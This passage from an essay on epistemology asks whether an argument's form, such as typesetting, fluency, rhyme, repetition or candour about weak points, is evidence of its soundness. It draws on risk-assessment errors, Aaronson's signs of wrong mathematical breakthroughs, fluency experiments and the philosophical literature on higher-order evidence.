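For the catastrophe, suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The effect is large only because the report's figure is so extreme. If the argument had given a probability of 10%, the same correction would barely change the estimate.

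A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is an optimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large database of biomedical research would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers don't need to be retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because his theory didn't include radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted.

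Their most worrying example is the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One influential analysis put the risk of a planet-destroying reaction below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. Part of it relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so the argument was unsound but its reassuring conclusion seems to have been true.

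Ord and colleagues recommend independent recalculation, separate arguments for the same conclusion, and a team whose job is to argue that the danger is real. They don't recommend studying the prose, but their estimate already depends on appearances. They explain a supposed one-in-ten-thousand chance of a serious error as one failure among 10,000 independent arguments "of similar apparent merit", which applies the principle about similar claims to arguments grouped by how good they look.

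Form can then refine the estimate. Adrian Kent noticed that different versions of the Brookhaven analysis misstated probabilities. Anyone comparing the versions could see an inconsistency without knowing any physics, and Ord and colleagues observe that even typesetting slips show that the chance of an erroneous estimate isn't zero. Suppose slips like these are three times as common in flawed reports as in sound ones. Seeing them would raise the chance of a flaw from one in a thousand to about three in a thousand, and the estimated risk of catastrophe from one in a million to about three in a million. This works only if the slips weren't already factored into the original one in a thousand.

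### Deciding what to check

An evaluator with more arguments than time must also choose which ones to check properly, and form can help with that even when it barely affects belief. In January 2008 several people asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a paper that claimed to have a fast method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a famous open problem. He hadn't read the paper, and replied that if he read all such papers he would have time for nothing else. Meanwhile László Babai, a leading expert on the problem, put everything else aside to study it. The author later withdrew the claim.

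In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson asks how to decide in ten minutes or less whether a paper claiming a breakthrough is worth reading. He admits he pays some attention to who the authors are, but he sets that aside because of the danger of elitism and uses only what the text shows. Several of his signs concern only form. One is that the authors don't use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. Others are that they announce a proof in the abstract but switch to phrases like "seems to work" by the end, spend pages on textbook definitions, or gush about the philosophical implications.

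Other signs on Aaronson's list require some understanding of the mathematics. The authors may have misunderstood the question, their method would prove something known to be false, or their techniques seem too weak for the problem. He considers the last sign the hardest to apply, but often the decisive one. A commenter objected that a celebrated 2002 paper, which gave a fast test for prime numbers, also lacked a new idea, ignored earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed because of what he had seen in the paper, including a new idea and some difficult number theory. People who know the field can disagree about whether a technique is too weak for a problem, but hardly about whether a paper uses TeX. This is roughly how content differs from form, and his ten-minute test uses both.

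Aaronson says that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, with very few false alarms. He offers this as a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but it can show why weak evidence is good enough for sorting. Suppose an expert receives 200 claimed breakthroughs a year, only one of them sound, and a full check takes 20 hours. Checking them all would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Suppose also that 60% of the unsound papers have some obvious bad sign, and that a sound one has it 2% of the time. Discarding every paper with the sign removes about 119 unsound ones and saves nearly 2,400 hours, more than a year of work, with a 2% chance of discarding the sound one. A paper that survives the sorting is still only 1.2% likely to be sound, up from 0.5%, so nobody should believe it just because it survived.

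This argument depends mostly on the low starting probability that a claim is right, which is easier to see now that people produce so many claims with chatbots. The post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* warns people who think they have made a discovery with a language model that many more people have been fooled than have found anything. In 4gravitons' *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong*, a physicist who receives such claims adds a sign from outside the text. Scientists are specialists, so a sender who has picked someone in the wrong specialty probably doesn't know the field.

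But a low starting probability for strangers with chatbots doesn't apply to everything AI writes. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson reported in 2026 that a Google DeepMind system had settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system also wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In 2008, Aaronson had dismissed the suggestion that everyone should write proofs that way, comparing it to telling an emergency room doctor that there would be fewer serious accidents if everyone buckled up.

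The detection rate for bad steps in a Lean proof is close to 1, so the proof's form adds almost no evidence about whether its steps follow. People still have to choose which proofs to spend time understanding. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, says that he hasn't read a Lean proof that ChatGPT generated in his field and doesn't intend to, and describes mathematicians arguing over whether they need to decipher such files or should just move on. The first of the ten signs, which concerns TeX, has lost more of its value than the others. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) says AI is useful for grammar and elaborate LaTeX tables, so correct typesetting no longer distinguishes a serious author.

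An evaluator who sorts papers by form is less likely to notice rejecting a good paper than letting a bad one through. The full check will probably find the flaw in a bad paper, but nobody reads the rejected ones, so the evaluator never learns that the sign was wrong. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician imagines getting a proof by post, in unfamiliar handwriting, from the Indian city of Erode. Erode is the birthplace of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught genius who introduced himself to English mathematicians by letter. Aaronson fears two errors, failing to recognise a modern Ramanujan and spending his life proofreading cranks. He takes comfort that in mathematics the truth comes out sooner or later. In fields where it doesn't, an evaluator could fully check a few rejected arguments chosen at random. This would use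 up some of the time saved by sorting, but it would catch some of the good arguments and show how often each sign goes wrong.

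## The view that form misleads limited evaluators

To use form as evidence, readers need at least a rough idea of how common each feature is among sound and unsound arguments. Sceptics think most readers have no such idea, and that their sense of what a good argument looks like mainly makes them easier to fool. Some sceptics argue from their own experience of being fooled, and others from the way experts debate in public. Psychologists have also found that people will rate a statement as truer because it rhymes or its print is easier to read.

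### Convincing arguments for false conclusions

In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes how, when he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history. The book seemed so obviously right that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating, but the replies to them made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He went back and forth like this for several more rounds.

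Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have proved their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a distorted memory of the fall of Atlantis if it is a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit, or of a lost Ice Age civilisation, or of giant waves from a meteor strike. A reader who finds all four theories convincing has been convinced by at least three false ones. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what archaeology professors believe, and if someone shows him a brilliant new argument about the Bronze Age, he plans to agree that it makes complete sense without changing his mind.

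He defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If unsound arguments are as likely to convince him as sound ones,

P(convincing | sound) = P(convincing | unsound)

then the likelihood ratio is 1, and he should believe exactly what he believed before. The calculation is right, but it needs the two probabilities to be almost exactly equal. Suppose that 95% of sound arguments in some field would convince him and 90% of unsound ones would, and that one in five is sound. Finding an argument convincing then raises the probability that it is sound from 20% to only 21%. But finding it unconvincing lowers the probability to 11%, because unsound arguments fail to convince him twice as often. So even a very gullible reader can learn something from the rare argument that leaves them cold.

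Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks the average uneducated person should be much more stubborn, since any politician or smooth-talking businessman could otherwise talk them into anything. He also admits that the policy has a drawback. People who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

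His evidence also comes from an unusual sample. He calls *Ages in Chaos* a good example of the best that pseudohistory has to offer, and people rarely pass on pseudohistory that convinces nobody. When books have survived because they are convincing, readers can hardly use convincingness to tell the true ones from the false. It might be a much better guide to the truth of reports that city engineers write because their job requires it.

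Some philosophers are more pessimistic. Hannon, in *Skepticism, Fallibilism, and Rational Evaluation*, argues that people often can't trust their own ability to weigh reasons and evidence. In his example, Irena reads several academic articles and concludes that the death penalty doesn't reduce the murder rate. She can give good reasons for this, but she already had moral views about the death penalty, and psychologists have found that people examine unwelcome evidence much more critically than welcome evidence. Her moral views probably determined which studies impressed her, without her realizing it.

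If Hannon is right, Irena goes wrong when she checks the content, which isn't obviously an argument against relying on form. Her politics can easily affect her judgement of whether a study controlled for the right things, but they can less easily affect her judgement of whether it states its sample size. She could still cheat by deciding that sample sizes matter only in studies she dislikes, so she would have to choose which features of form to count before she knew which side they favoured.

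Defenders of form have a more general reply to Alexander, which is that convincingness is a reader's reaction to many features at once. The reaction can be worthless even if some of the features are informative. Take 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones, and suppose they divide up like this:

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Marks its weak points | 60 | 30 |
| Announces that the matter is beyond doubt | 30 | 60 |
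| Neither | 10 | 10 |

A reader who finds both candour and certainty persuasive will be convinced by 90 of the sound arguments and 90 of the unsound ones, so for this reader convincingness has a ratio of exactly 1. Yet an argument with its weak points marked has a 67% chance of being sound, and one presented as certain has a 33% chance. The reader would judge soundness much better by asking which feature had persuaded them.

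Alexander does something similar. He couldn't judge the cranks' evidence, but he could see that their theories were incompatible, which takes no knowledge of Near Eastern history. He could also see who had a professorship. Still, his experience gives readers good reason to doubt their own sense of which features matter. The numbers in the table are also invented, and someone would have to find the real ones.

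### Skilled debaters and real experts

Goldman himself calls it "a very delicate matter" to infer expertise from the way someone argues, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can have "stylistic polish" without knowing more than their opponents. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it, as they did when the sophists taught rhetoric in ancient Greece and still do in courts where each side hires its own experts.

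Such a market weakens smoothness as evidence of expertise. Suppose 80% of real experts and 20% of impostors answer questions smoothly, so that smoothness has a ratio of 4. If half the impostors then hire a coach who makes all of them smooth, the share of smooth impostors rises to 60% and the ratio falls to 1.3. A novice who learned to trust smoothness before the coaches arrived can't detect the change from the answers alone. Brewer's point therefore applies to particular settings. A feature may be nearly worthless as evidence in a courtroom but still useful in an internal memo that nobody expected an outsider to read.

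Goldman hoped that novices could look past polish and judge dialectical superiority by noticing which expert keeps answering the other's arguments. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can tell dialectical superiority from polish. Smooth rebuttals show that a speaker knows the issues and argues well, but an industry's paid advocate may do both. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. He suspects that public disputes about climate change have lasted so long partly because both sides seem to have good arguments and replies.

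He makes the same kind of objection to Goldman's other suggestions. A novice could count how many experts agree, but agreement is only good evidence if the experts are independent enough of one another. Scientists rightly rely on each other all the time, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell when they are relying on each other too much. A novice could look at track records, but those can be hard to read even in ordinary life. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic is evidently good at fitting brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. (A city that judged its engineers by whether the new pipes leaked would have the same problem.)

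Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges a question outside their own field, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. We are usually right to distrust such judgements, because even an excellent virologist may not know enough economics to say whether a lockdown was worth its costs. A novice who decides between two economists knows even less, and so has at least as much reason to distrust their own verdict.

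Levy thinks everyone already uses Goldman's criteria, which he doesn't dispute, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a person with a doctorate, and someone who trusts a particular news channel will trust the experts it invites. Climate sceptics and people who trust climate scientists both look at credentials, and both find impressive ones on their own side. Advice to look harder won't help a person who started out trusting the wrong institutions.

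Of the sceptical arguments, this one is strongest when applied to disputes that organised groups keep alive, and it is weaker elsewhere. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some bad testimony, and the disputes that remain are the ones the criteria couldn't settle. Suppose that in 80 of 100 disputes one side soon runs out of answers, and people stop listening to it. Anyone who studies the remaining 20 will find that both sides always have an answer, and may conclude that having an answer is useless as evidence. It was useful in the other 80, but people have forgotten those disputes. Unless a pipe manufacturer paid for it, the water-pipe document probably resembles the 80 more than the 20.

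Levy's argument also conflates two things a novice might need to know. A novice can see without any expertise that an author marks weak points or leaves an objection unanswered, though it may take a lot of expertise to know how much that counts as evidence. But the novice can rely on someone else's estimate, just as a patient can use a medical test without understanding the chemistry if someone has published how often the test is wrong. Levy could fairly say that this is one more case of extending trust, since the patient has to trust whoever published the figures. His argument does rule out a novice estimating form ratios correctly without help.

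Levy would rather change the signals than train readers. When buyers could no longer rely on knowing a seller personally, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and food quality laws. He wants equivalent institutions for information, so that the signs people already respond to match reliability better. In this report's terms, he wants institutions to raise the form ratio, which only makes sense if readers will keep using form as evidence.

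### Print, rhyme and repetition

Most of the experiments that sceptics can cite concern *processing fluency*, how easy or difficult it feels to take something in. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in colours that were easy to read (blue or red), and others in colours that were harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the easy-to-read statements true significantly more often than chance, and the harder-to-read ones about as often as chance.

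Rhyme seems to have a similar effect. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) collected 30 rhyming sayings that readers were unlikely to know, such as "Woes unite foes". They wrote two non-rhyming versions of each, such as "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students each read ten sayings that rhymed and twenty that didn't, and rated on a nine-point scale how accurately each described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two non-rhyming versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. The students found all the versions equally easy to understand. When the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate, all 60 said no.

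The rewriting may explain some of that gap, since "Great spenders are bad loaners" is clumsy as well as unrhymed. But the same two psychologists found the effect again in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), and it shrank when they warned readers to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. So readers had been mixing the two, and could partly stop once warned.

The oldest finding of this kind is that people are more likely to judge a statement true if they have heard it before. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 1977 experiment in which people listened to forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and rated how likely each was to be true. In a second session they heard twenty of those statements again, along with twenty new ones, and gave the repeated ones higher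 ratings. The effect doesn't depend on remembering the statement. In a 1992 experiment, people learned that one speaker's statements were all false. They later judged those statements true more often than statements they had never heard, apparently because the statements felt familiar and people had forgotten their source.

These experiments used single statements without reasons. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested arguments instead. They gave students either three or nine arguments for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam, and the arguments were either all strong or all weak. Some students believed the exam might start soon enough to affect them, and others believed it was years away. Students who thought it wouldn't affect them agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when all nine were weak. Students who thought it might affect them agreed more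 after nine strong arguments than after three, but less after nine weak arguments than after three. Students who had no reason to read closely apparently relied on the number of arguments instead of their quality. Length had a similar effect on the least informed students in Wood and colleagues' experiment on environmental preservation.

The evidence for the effect of repetition is excellent, but there is much less for the effect of print. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists experiments that found the repetition effect with trivia, rumours, opinions, fake news, product claims and health information. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes repetition as one of the strongest ways to make a statement feel easy to process. *Processing of veracity cues* notes that there is little research on visual ease compared with repetition.

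The evidence for poetic form is mixed. In *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty* (2020), Mane Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues tested sentences that repeat a phrase in reverse order, like "all for one, one for all". These sentences seemed truer than paraphrases in three of the four studies, which had 797 participants in total. The evidence for concrete wording is the weakest. An early study suggested that it made statements more believable, but in two large replication attempts, with 246 and 220 people, the effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation and may have been zero.

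People also don't use every cue that researchers give them. In the first experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, readers could see whether a claim came from an expert or a layperson, and some claims came with a picture that was irrelevant to their truth. The readers relied on the source, and the pictures made no difference. A student who has to decide from the print alone whether Osorno is in Chile is in an unusually bad position, because the student's detection rate is zero and the researchers have removed every cue except the one they are testing.

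### Whether ease is a bad guide

The researchers also set the cue's evidential value by showing true and false statements equally often in each colour. This fixes the ratio at 1, but people behave as if it were higher. As with Wood and colleagues' experiment on length, the result leaves open whether people are wrong to use the cue outside the laboratory.

In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people treat ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two go together, and tested this by teaching some people the opposite. In a training phase, people saw statements they could recognise as true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours" or "Aluminium is heavier than gold". For one group, all the true statements were easy to read and all the false ones were hard to read. For the other group, this was reversed. Everyone then judged obscure statements, including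 one about how cactuses reproduce. The first group trusted the statements that were easy to read, while the second trusted the hard ones.

So the preference for ease isn't fixed. A person who can learn in one session that ease goes with falsehood is adjusting to something like a form ratio, even if not consciously. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, similarly concluded that repetition makes a statement feel easy automatically, but that people can change how they interpret the feeling. This flexibility seems to have limits. Unkelbach found that a lesson people had learned from colour carried over to repetition, but later experiments found that it did not, and that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse. This greater resistance would be expected if people have had a lifetime of evidence about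 repeated statements and hardly any about coloured ones.

Whether the lifelong lesson is correct is a separate question. Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is, as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. They assume that a statement becomes easier to process when a person has met it before, and that this happens to true and false statements equally. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | easy) = P(true)

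If 90% of the statements someone has encountered are true, then 90% of the ones that feel easy are also true, so believing them is a good policy.

This result is weaker than it looks as a defence of form. Under their assumption ease has a ratio of exactly 1, so the 90% comes entirely from the base rate. Their standard for a justified cue is also low, since it only has to produce more correct answers than guessing. They estimate from an experiment with 71 students that people judge about 60% of familiar statements true. If 90% of those statements are true, the share of correct judgements is

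0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

That is better than a coin toss, but someone who ignored ease and called every statement true would be right 90% of the time.

In a footnote, Reber and Unkelbach give a different calculation, suggested by a reviewer of their paper. It counts all possible statements, including the countless false ones that nobody has made. Suppose one possible statement in a thousand is true, a third of the true ones feel easy because people have repeated them, and only one in a thousand of the false ones feels easy. True statements are then 333 times as likely as false ones to feel easy, and ease raises the probability of truth from 0.1% to 25%. Ease is extremely informative here, but an easy statement is still probably false, whereas in the first calculation ease was uninformative and an easy statement was probably true. Whether familiarity is evidence is therefore a different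 question from whether people should believe what feels familiar, and a defender of form needs to show only that it is evidence.

Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect that statements that are easier to process are more often true. First, the Great Pyramid's height has one correct figure and any number of wrong ones, so people who get it wrong will tend to disagree with each other, and the correct figure should come up more often than any particular wrong one. Second, true statements fit together, and some evidence suggests that people process coherent material more easily. Neither reason helps much against someone who deliberately repeats the same falsehood, and neither applies to rhyme. A saying that rhymes is easy to remember whether or not it is true, but one that doesn't rhyme may need to be true to survive, so old sayings that rhyme could even be slightly less accurate than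 those that don't.

### Two different mistakes

Sceptics often treat two different mistakes as proof that form misleads people. One is using a feature that carries no information, as when a reader trusts a claim because the print is dark. The other is using a feature after it has stopped being informative, as when a reader checks a claim thoroughly and then trusts it more because it is well written. Good writing may have been excellent evidence before the check, but the check made it redundant.

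Most of the experiments concern the first mistake, but they can't settle whether people make it, because the researchers made the cue uninformative. The second mistake is easier to demonstrate. If someone already knows the answer, repetition should make no difference, however well it tracks truth outside the experiment. *That's just like, your opinion, man* lists the finding that repetition has an effect even when people know the information is wrong. This seems to be better evidence for the sceptics than anything about rhyme or print, since the effect would be a mistake whatever the real form ratio is.

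Believing a statement more after hearing it repeated, even when one knows it is false, could still be partly reasonable, because few people are completely certain of what they know. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a statement is false, and repetition is twice as likely for a true statement as for a false one (a likelihood ratio of 2). By Bayes' rule, hearing the statement again should raise its probability from 5% to about 10%, so only a larger rise would be a mistake. In at least one experiment, the researchers judged what people knew from how a separate group had answered, so some participants may not have known the answer. To show how serious this mistake is, researchers would need to measure how sure each person was beforehand and compare the change in belief with what the real ratio would justify.

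The two mistakes also call for different remedies. The first requires finding out how often the feature accompanies sound arguments compared with unsound ones, and ignoring it if the ratio is close to 1. To avoid the second, double counting, readers have to keep track of which parts they have checked and how well, and give weight to form only for the rest. A reader who has added up every column in the water-pipe document's cost tables should no longer treat their neat layout as evidence that the totals are right. The same neatness may still be a fair clue to how carefully the author built the corrosion model, which the reader couldn't check.

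The impression made by an argument's form is hardest to set aside after the argument has failed a check. Someone who has found a fatal error in a beautifully written argument may still feel that the argument must have some merit, even after rereading the step and confirming the error.

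## Would a perfect reasoner have any use for form?

Someone who has checked every line of an argument may still have reason to trust it more for being neatly written if they are unsure that the check went well. Otherwise, they seem to be double counting. The argument that a complete check makes form irrelevant assumes a check without errors, but leaves open whether the checker must also be certain that it had none. Philosophers have argued about this kind of certainty for about two decades, using examples of proofs, pilots and tired doctors.

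### A proof and a cup of coffee

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?*, imagines proving a fairly complicated theorem of logic and checking the proof several times. He is extremely confident, but he still shouldn't bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. He has made mistakes in balancing his chequebook, even after going over the sums repeatedly. Let T be the theorem, and let M be the statement that a mistake in reasoning has led him to believe T when it is false. M implies that T is false, so

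P(T) ≤ 1 − P(M)

and anyone who gives M even a tiny probability can't be certain of T.

Standard probability theory requires certainty of T, because T is a truth of logic. Christensen objects that making himself certain of T would make his beliefs less rational. This differs from the common objection that the requirement asks too much of human beings, since he could easily make himself certain of this one theorem.

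Christensen argues that someone who has proved T can't dismiss M just because T implies that M is false. He imagines having coffee with a friend called Jocko and then proving T, his palms sweaty with excitement. A trusted colleague comes in and says that Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it prone to errors in reasoning, and the other 1% are immune. Most of its victims notice nothing except sweaty palms. It would be absurd for Christensen to answer that he must be immune because his proof is correct. He thinks this answer would be irrational even if he were immune and the proof had no flaw. But if proving T were enough to dismiss the doubt raised by the chequebook, it would also be enough to dismiss this much stronger one.

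An ideal reasoner can have the same doubt, because she may not know that she is reliable. A perfect record doesn't rule out a first mistake today, and she could have an impairment that she can't feel. She also can't establish her reliability by proving 10,000 theorems and finding no errors, because she would be relying on the ability in question to check the proofs. Christensen compares this to a driver who reads the fuel level off the gauge, sees that it matches what the gauge shows, and concludes that the gauge is accurate. Finding her theorems in a logic textbook would be evidence that she is reliable, but it wouldn't make her certain.

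Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict. Beliefs should respect logic, which requires certainty of T. They should follow the evidence, which leaves some chance that she has made a mistake. And they should reflect what she thinks about the reliability of the reasoning that produced them, which rules out being certain of T while doubting the proof. He calls this a Murphy's Law for epistemology: if something could have gone wrong in her reasoning, something has, because she will fall short of at least one ideal. He still regards all three as ideals, just as scientists value both simplicity and fit with the data even when they can't maximize both.

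### A pilot short of oxygen

Evidence about how well one has reasoned is *higher-order evidence*. In the standard example, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot called Aisha wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps make one answer 99% likely, and she correctly works out that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves the pilot feeling clear-headed. Pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

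It would be reckless for Aisha to head out over the Pacific, and many philosophers think her confidence should fall to about 50%. But she has learned nothing new about the fuel, and someone on the ground with the same readings should stay at 99%. So Aisha apparently has to set aside good evidence and good reasoning that she still has. If she could use them, she could argue that she had reached the answer the readings support, and that hypoxia therefore hadn't affected her. A pilot who had botched the calculation would find the same argument just as convincing. Many philosophers therefore accept Independence, which is roughly the principle that Aisha must judge her reliability without relying on the reasoning in question.

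Independence has the strange consequence that higher-order evidence like Aisha's altitude can only make a perfect reasoner less accurate. If Aisha never makes mistakes, ignoring the altitude will leave her 99% confident and nearly always right, while respecting it will lower her confidence to 50%.

Miriam Schoenfield has suggested that the best plan to follow may differ from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10, even though "leave at 10:30" would be the better plan if she followed it. Similarly, "believe what the gauges support" is best for a pilot who will carry it out, but a pilot who thinks she might fail should adopt a more cautious plan. "Ignore form once the check is complete" works perfectly for anyone whose check really is complete, but it may not be the best plan to make for someone who could be mistaken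 about that.

### Whether self-doubt can touch logic

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that an ideal reasoner should never lose confidence in a theorem. In his view, logical truths justify belief in themselves, so everyone always has a conclusive reason to be certain of them, and no evidence about drugs can weaken that reason. He supports this by comparing two victims of a deceiving demon. One has false beliefs about the world around her because the demon has faked her experiences, but she may still be perfectly rational. The other believes contradictions because the demon has made them seem true, which Smithies counts as damage to her rationality.

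Smithies still has to explain why Christensen shouldn't ignore the drugged coffee. He distinguishes having a good reason for a belief from basing the belief properly on that reason. Someone who guesses that a theorem is true has a conclusive reason to believe it, but isn't using it. The drugged logician has the same problem, since the habits of mind that made him trust a good proof could easily have led him to trust a bad one. By ordinary standards of rationality, which allow for human limitations, he should lose confidence and turn down the bet of a house against a nickel, though by ideal standards he should accept it.

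An ideal reasoner doesn't have this problem, because she never mistakes a bad proof for a good one. Smithies accepts that she could get misleading evidence that the drug had impaired her. She should then be certain that T is true while thinking she may well have reasoned badly to reach it.

Michael Titelbaum reaches a related result in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality", so a rational person can't be wrong about what rationality requires in her situation. His argument assumes that *epistemic akrasia*, holding a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it, is irrational. Suppose Aisha's readings require her to believe that she has enough fuel, but hypoxia makes it rational for her to think that they forbid this belief. She must then either hold a belief she considers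 irrational or give up one that rationality requires. Titelbaum would say that her view of the requirements was never rational. He allows that a rational person can be unsure which situation she is in, so his thesis doesn't rule out every kind of self-doubt.

Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, replies that Smithies gives the ideal reasoner an absurd picture of herself. Dr. Smart, a logician who never makes mistakes, writes a flawless proof and then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her. On Smithies's view, she should think that her proof is probably flawed but be certain that the theorem is true. A flawed proof can reach a true conclusion only by accident, so she must think she was probably lucky. If this happens many times, she must believe in an incredible run of luck. If a flawed proof has an even chance of reaching a true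 conclusion, twenty flawed proofs would all do so only about once in a million times.

Skipper also questions whether the drugged human logician has a conclusive reason he can't use. A baseball fan who believes out of wishful thinking that his team will win may have good evidence that it will, and he could in principle have based his belief on that evidence. The logician can't do the same, however well he reasons, because his evidence about the drug stops him. Skipper takes this as a sign that the evidence has removed the reason itself, though he admits the principle behind this objection may have exceptions.

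Skipper isn't satisfied with Christensen's three conflicting ideals either. If nobody can be required to do the impossible, Dr. Smart can't be required to meet all three, and it seems clear that she should give up the one that demands certainty of the theorem. Christensen agrees that lowering her confidence is the best response. Skipper therefore sees little difference between Christensen's view and the simpler one he prefers, that ideal rationality doesn't require logical omniscience.

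The objection about luck seems the strongest of these. Smithies can answer that Dr. Smart's certainty comes from logic and not from any belief about her luck, so his position is consistent. But the ideal standard then doesn't help someone who can't tell whether they meet it, and Smithies and Skipper both advise everyone else to lose confidence.

### Whether a verdict replaces the evidence behind it

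If Aisha should drop to 50%, her gauges must no longer support her conclusion as strongly as they did. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, argues that Christensen and others need an unstated principle to explain this, namely that once someone has made a judgement, the fact that they made it screens off the evidence they based it on. Aisha's only evidence would then be the fact that she judged the fuel sufficient, which is worthless as evidence at her altitude.

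Weatherson thinks the principle is false. In one of his examples, a doctor called Helen has been on duty for 12 hours. Doctors that far into a shift tend to be too cautious, and although Helen is an exception, she has no reason to think so. She concludes that a certain drug is probably right for a patient in some discomfort, but that it could do harm and more tests would settle the matter. If she had only her judgement and the known bias to go on, she should become more confident and prescribe the drug without the tests. Weatherson calls doing so a horrible breach of good medical practice.

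This example is weaker than it looks, because Weatherson also argues that rules for action can differ from rules for belief. A doctor may have to know that she knows a drug is safe before prescribing it. If so, Helen could reasonably become more confident and still have a duty to order the tests.

Weatherson's other objection is harder to answer. If a judgement replaces the evidence for it, a second judgement based on the first should replace the first, and so on without end. He describes someone slightly overconfident about baseball who, by his formula, should say 73% when inclined to say 75%. Applying the same correction to 73% gives 71%, and repeating it leads towards 50%, even if the home team is plainly much stronger. Stopping after one correction would prevent this, but Weatherson sees no good reason to stop there instead of at the original evidence. He thinks people can sometimes go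 on believing what their evidence supports, even when they are no longer justified in believing that the evidence supports it.

Christensen may not want the principle anyway. He imagines that Cherry, who reasons flawlessly, and Kelly, who makes mistakes, become equally confident of the same conclusion and have equally mild doubts about themselves. He insists that Cherry's confidence is more rational. If a verdict entirely replaced the reasoning behind it, her confidence would be no more rational than Kelly's.

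### Reasoning as an instrument

In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield tries to fit these cases into ordinary Bayesian reasoning. This is difficult because a perfect Bayesian pilot knows, before she boards the plane, how likely the fuel is to be sufficient given any set of readings, and later hypoxia has no bearing on that. According to her initial probabilities, she should therefore ignore the hypoxia.

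One remedy is for the pilot to treat her own reasoning as an instrument, like a thermometer. An instrument that is right only half the time, whichever answer is true, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its reading should not change the user's estimate. People should likewise disregard a witness, or their own colour vision, once they learn that it is useless. The same rule seems to explain why the pilot should go back to 50%.

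Schoenfield finds that the remedy breaks down if the pilot's doubt is about what her readings rationally support. To return to 50% on that question, she must have started at 50%. But if she was evenly divided over which answer the readings supported, then the readings alone should have left her at 50% about the fuel. That means they supported neither answer, contrary to the example's starting assumption. A pilot who notices this can no longer judge that the readings support having enough fuel, so she has no judgment left to treat as an instrument's output.

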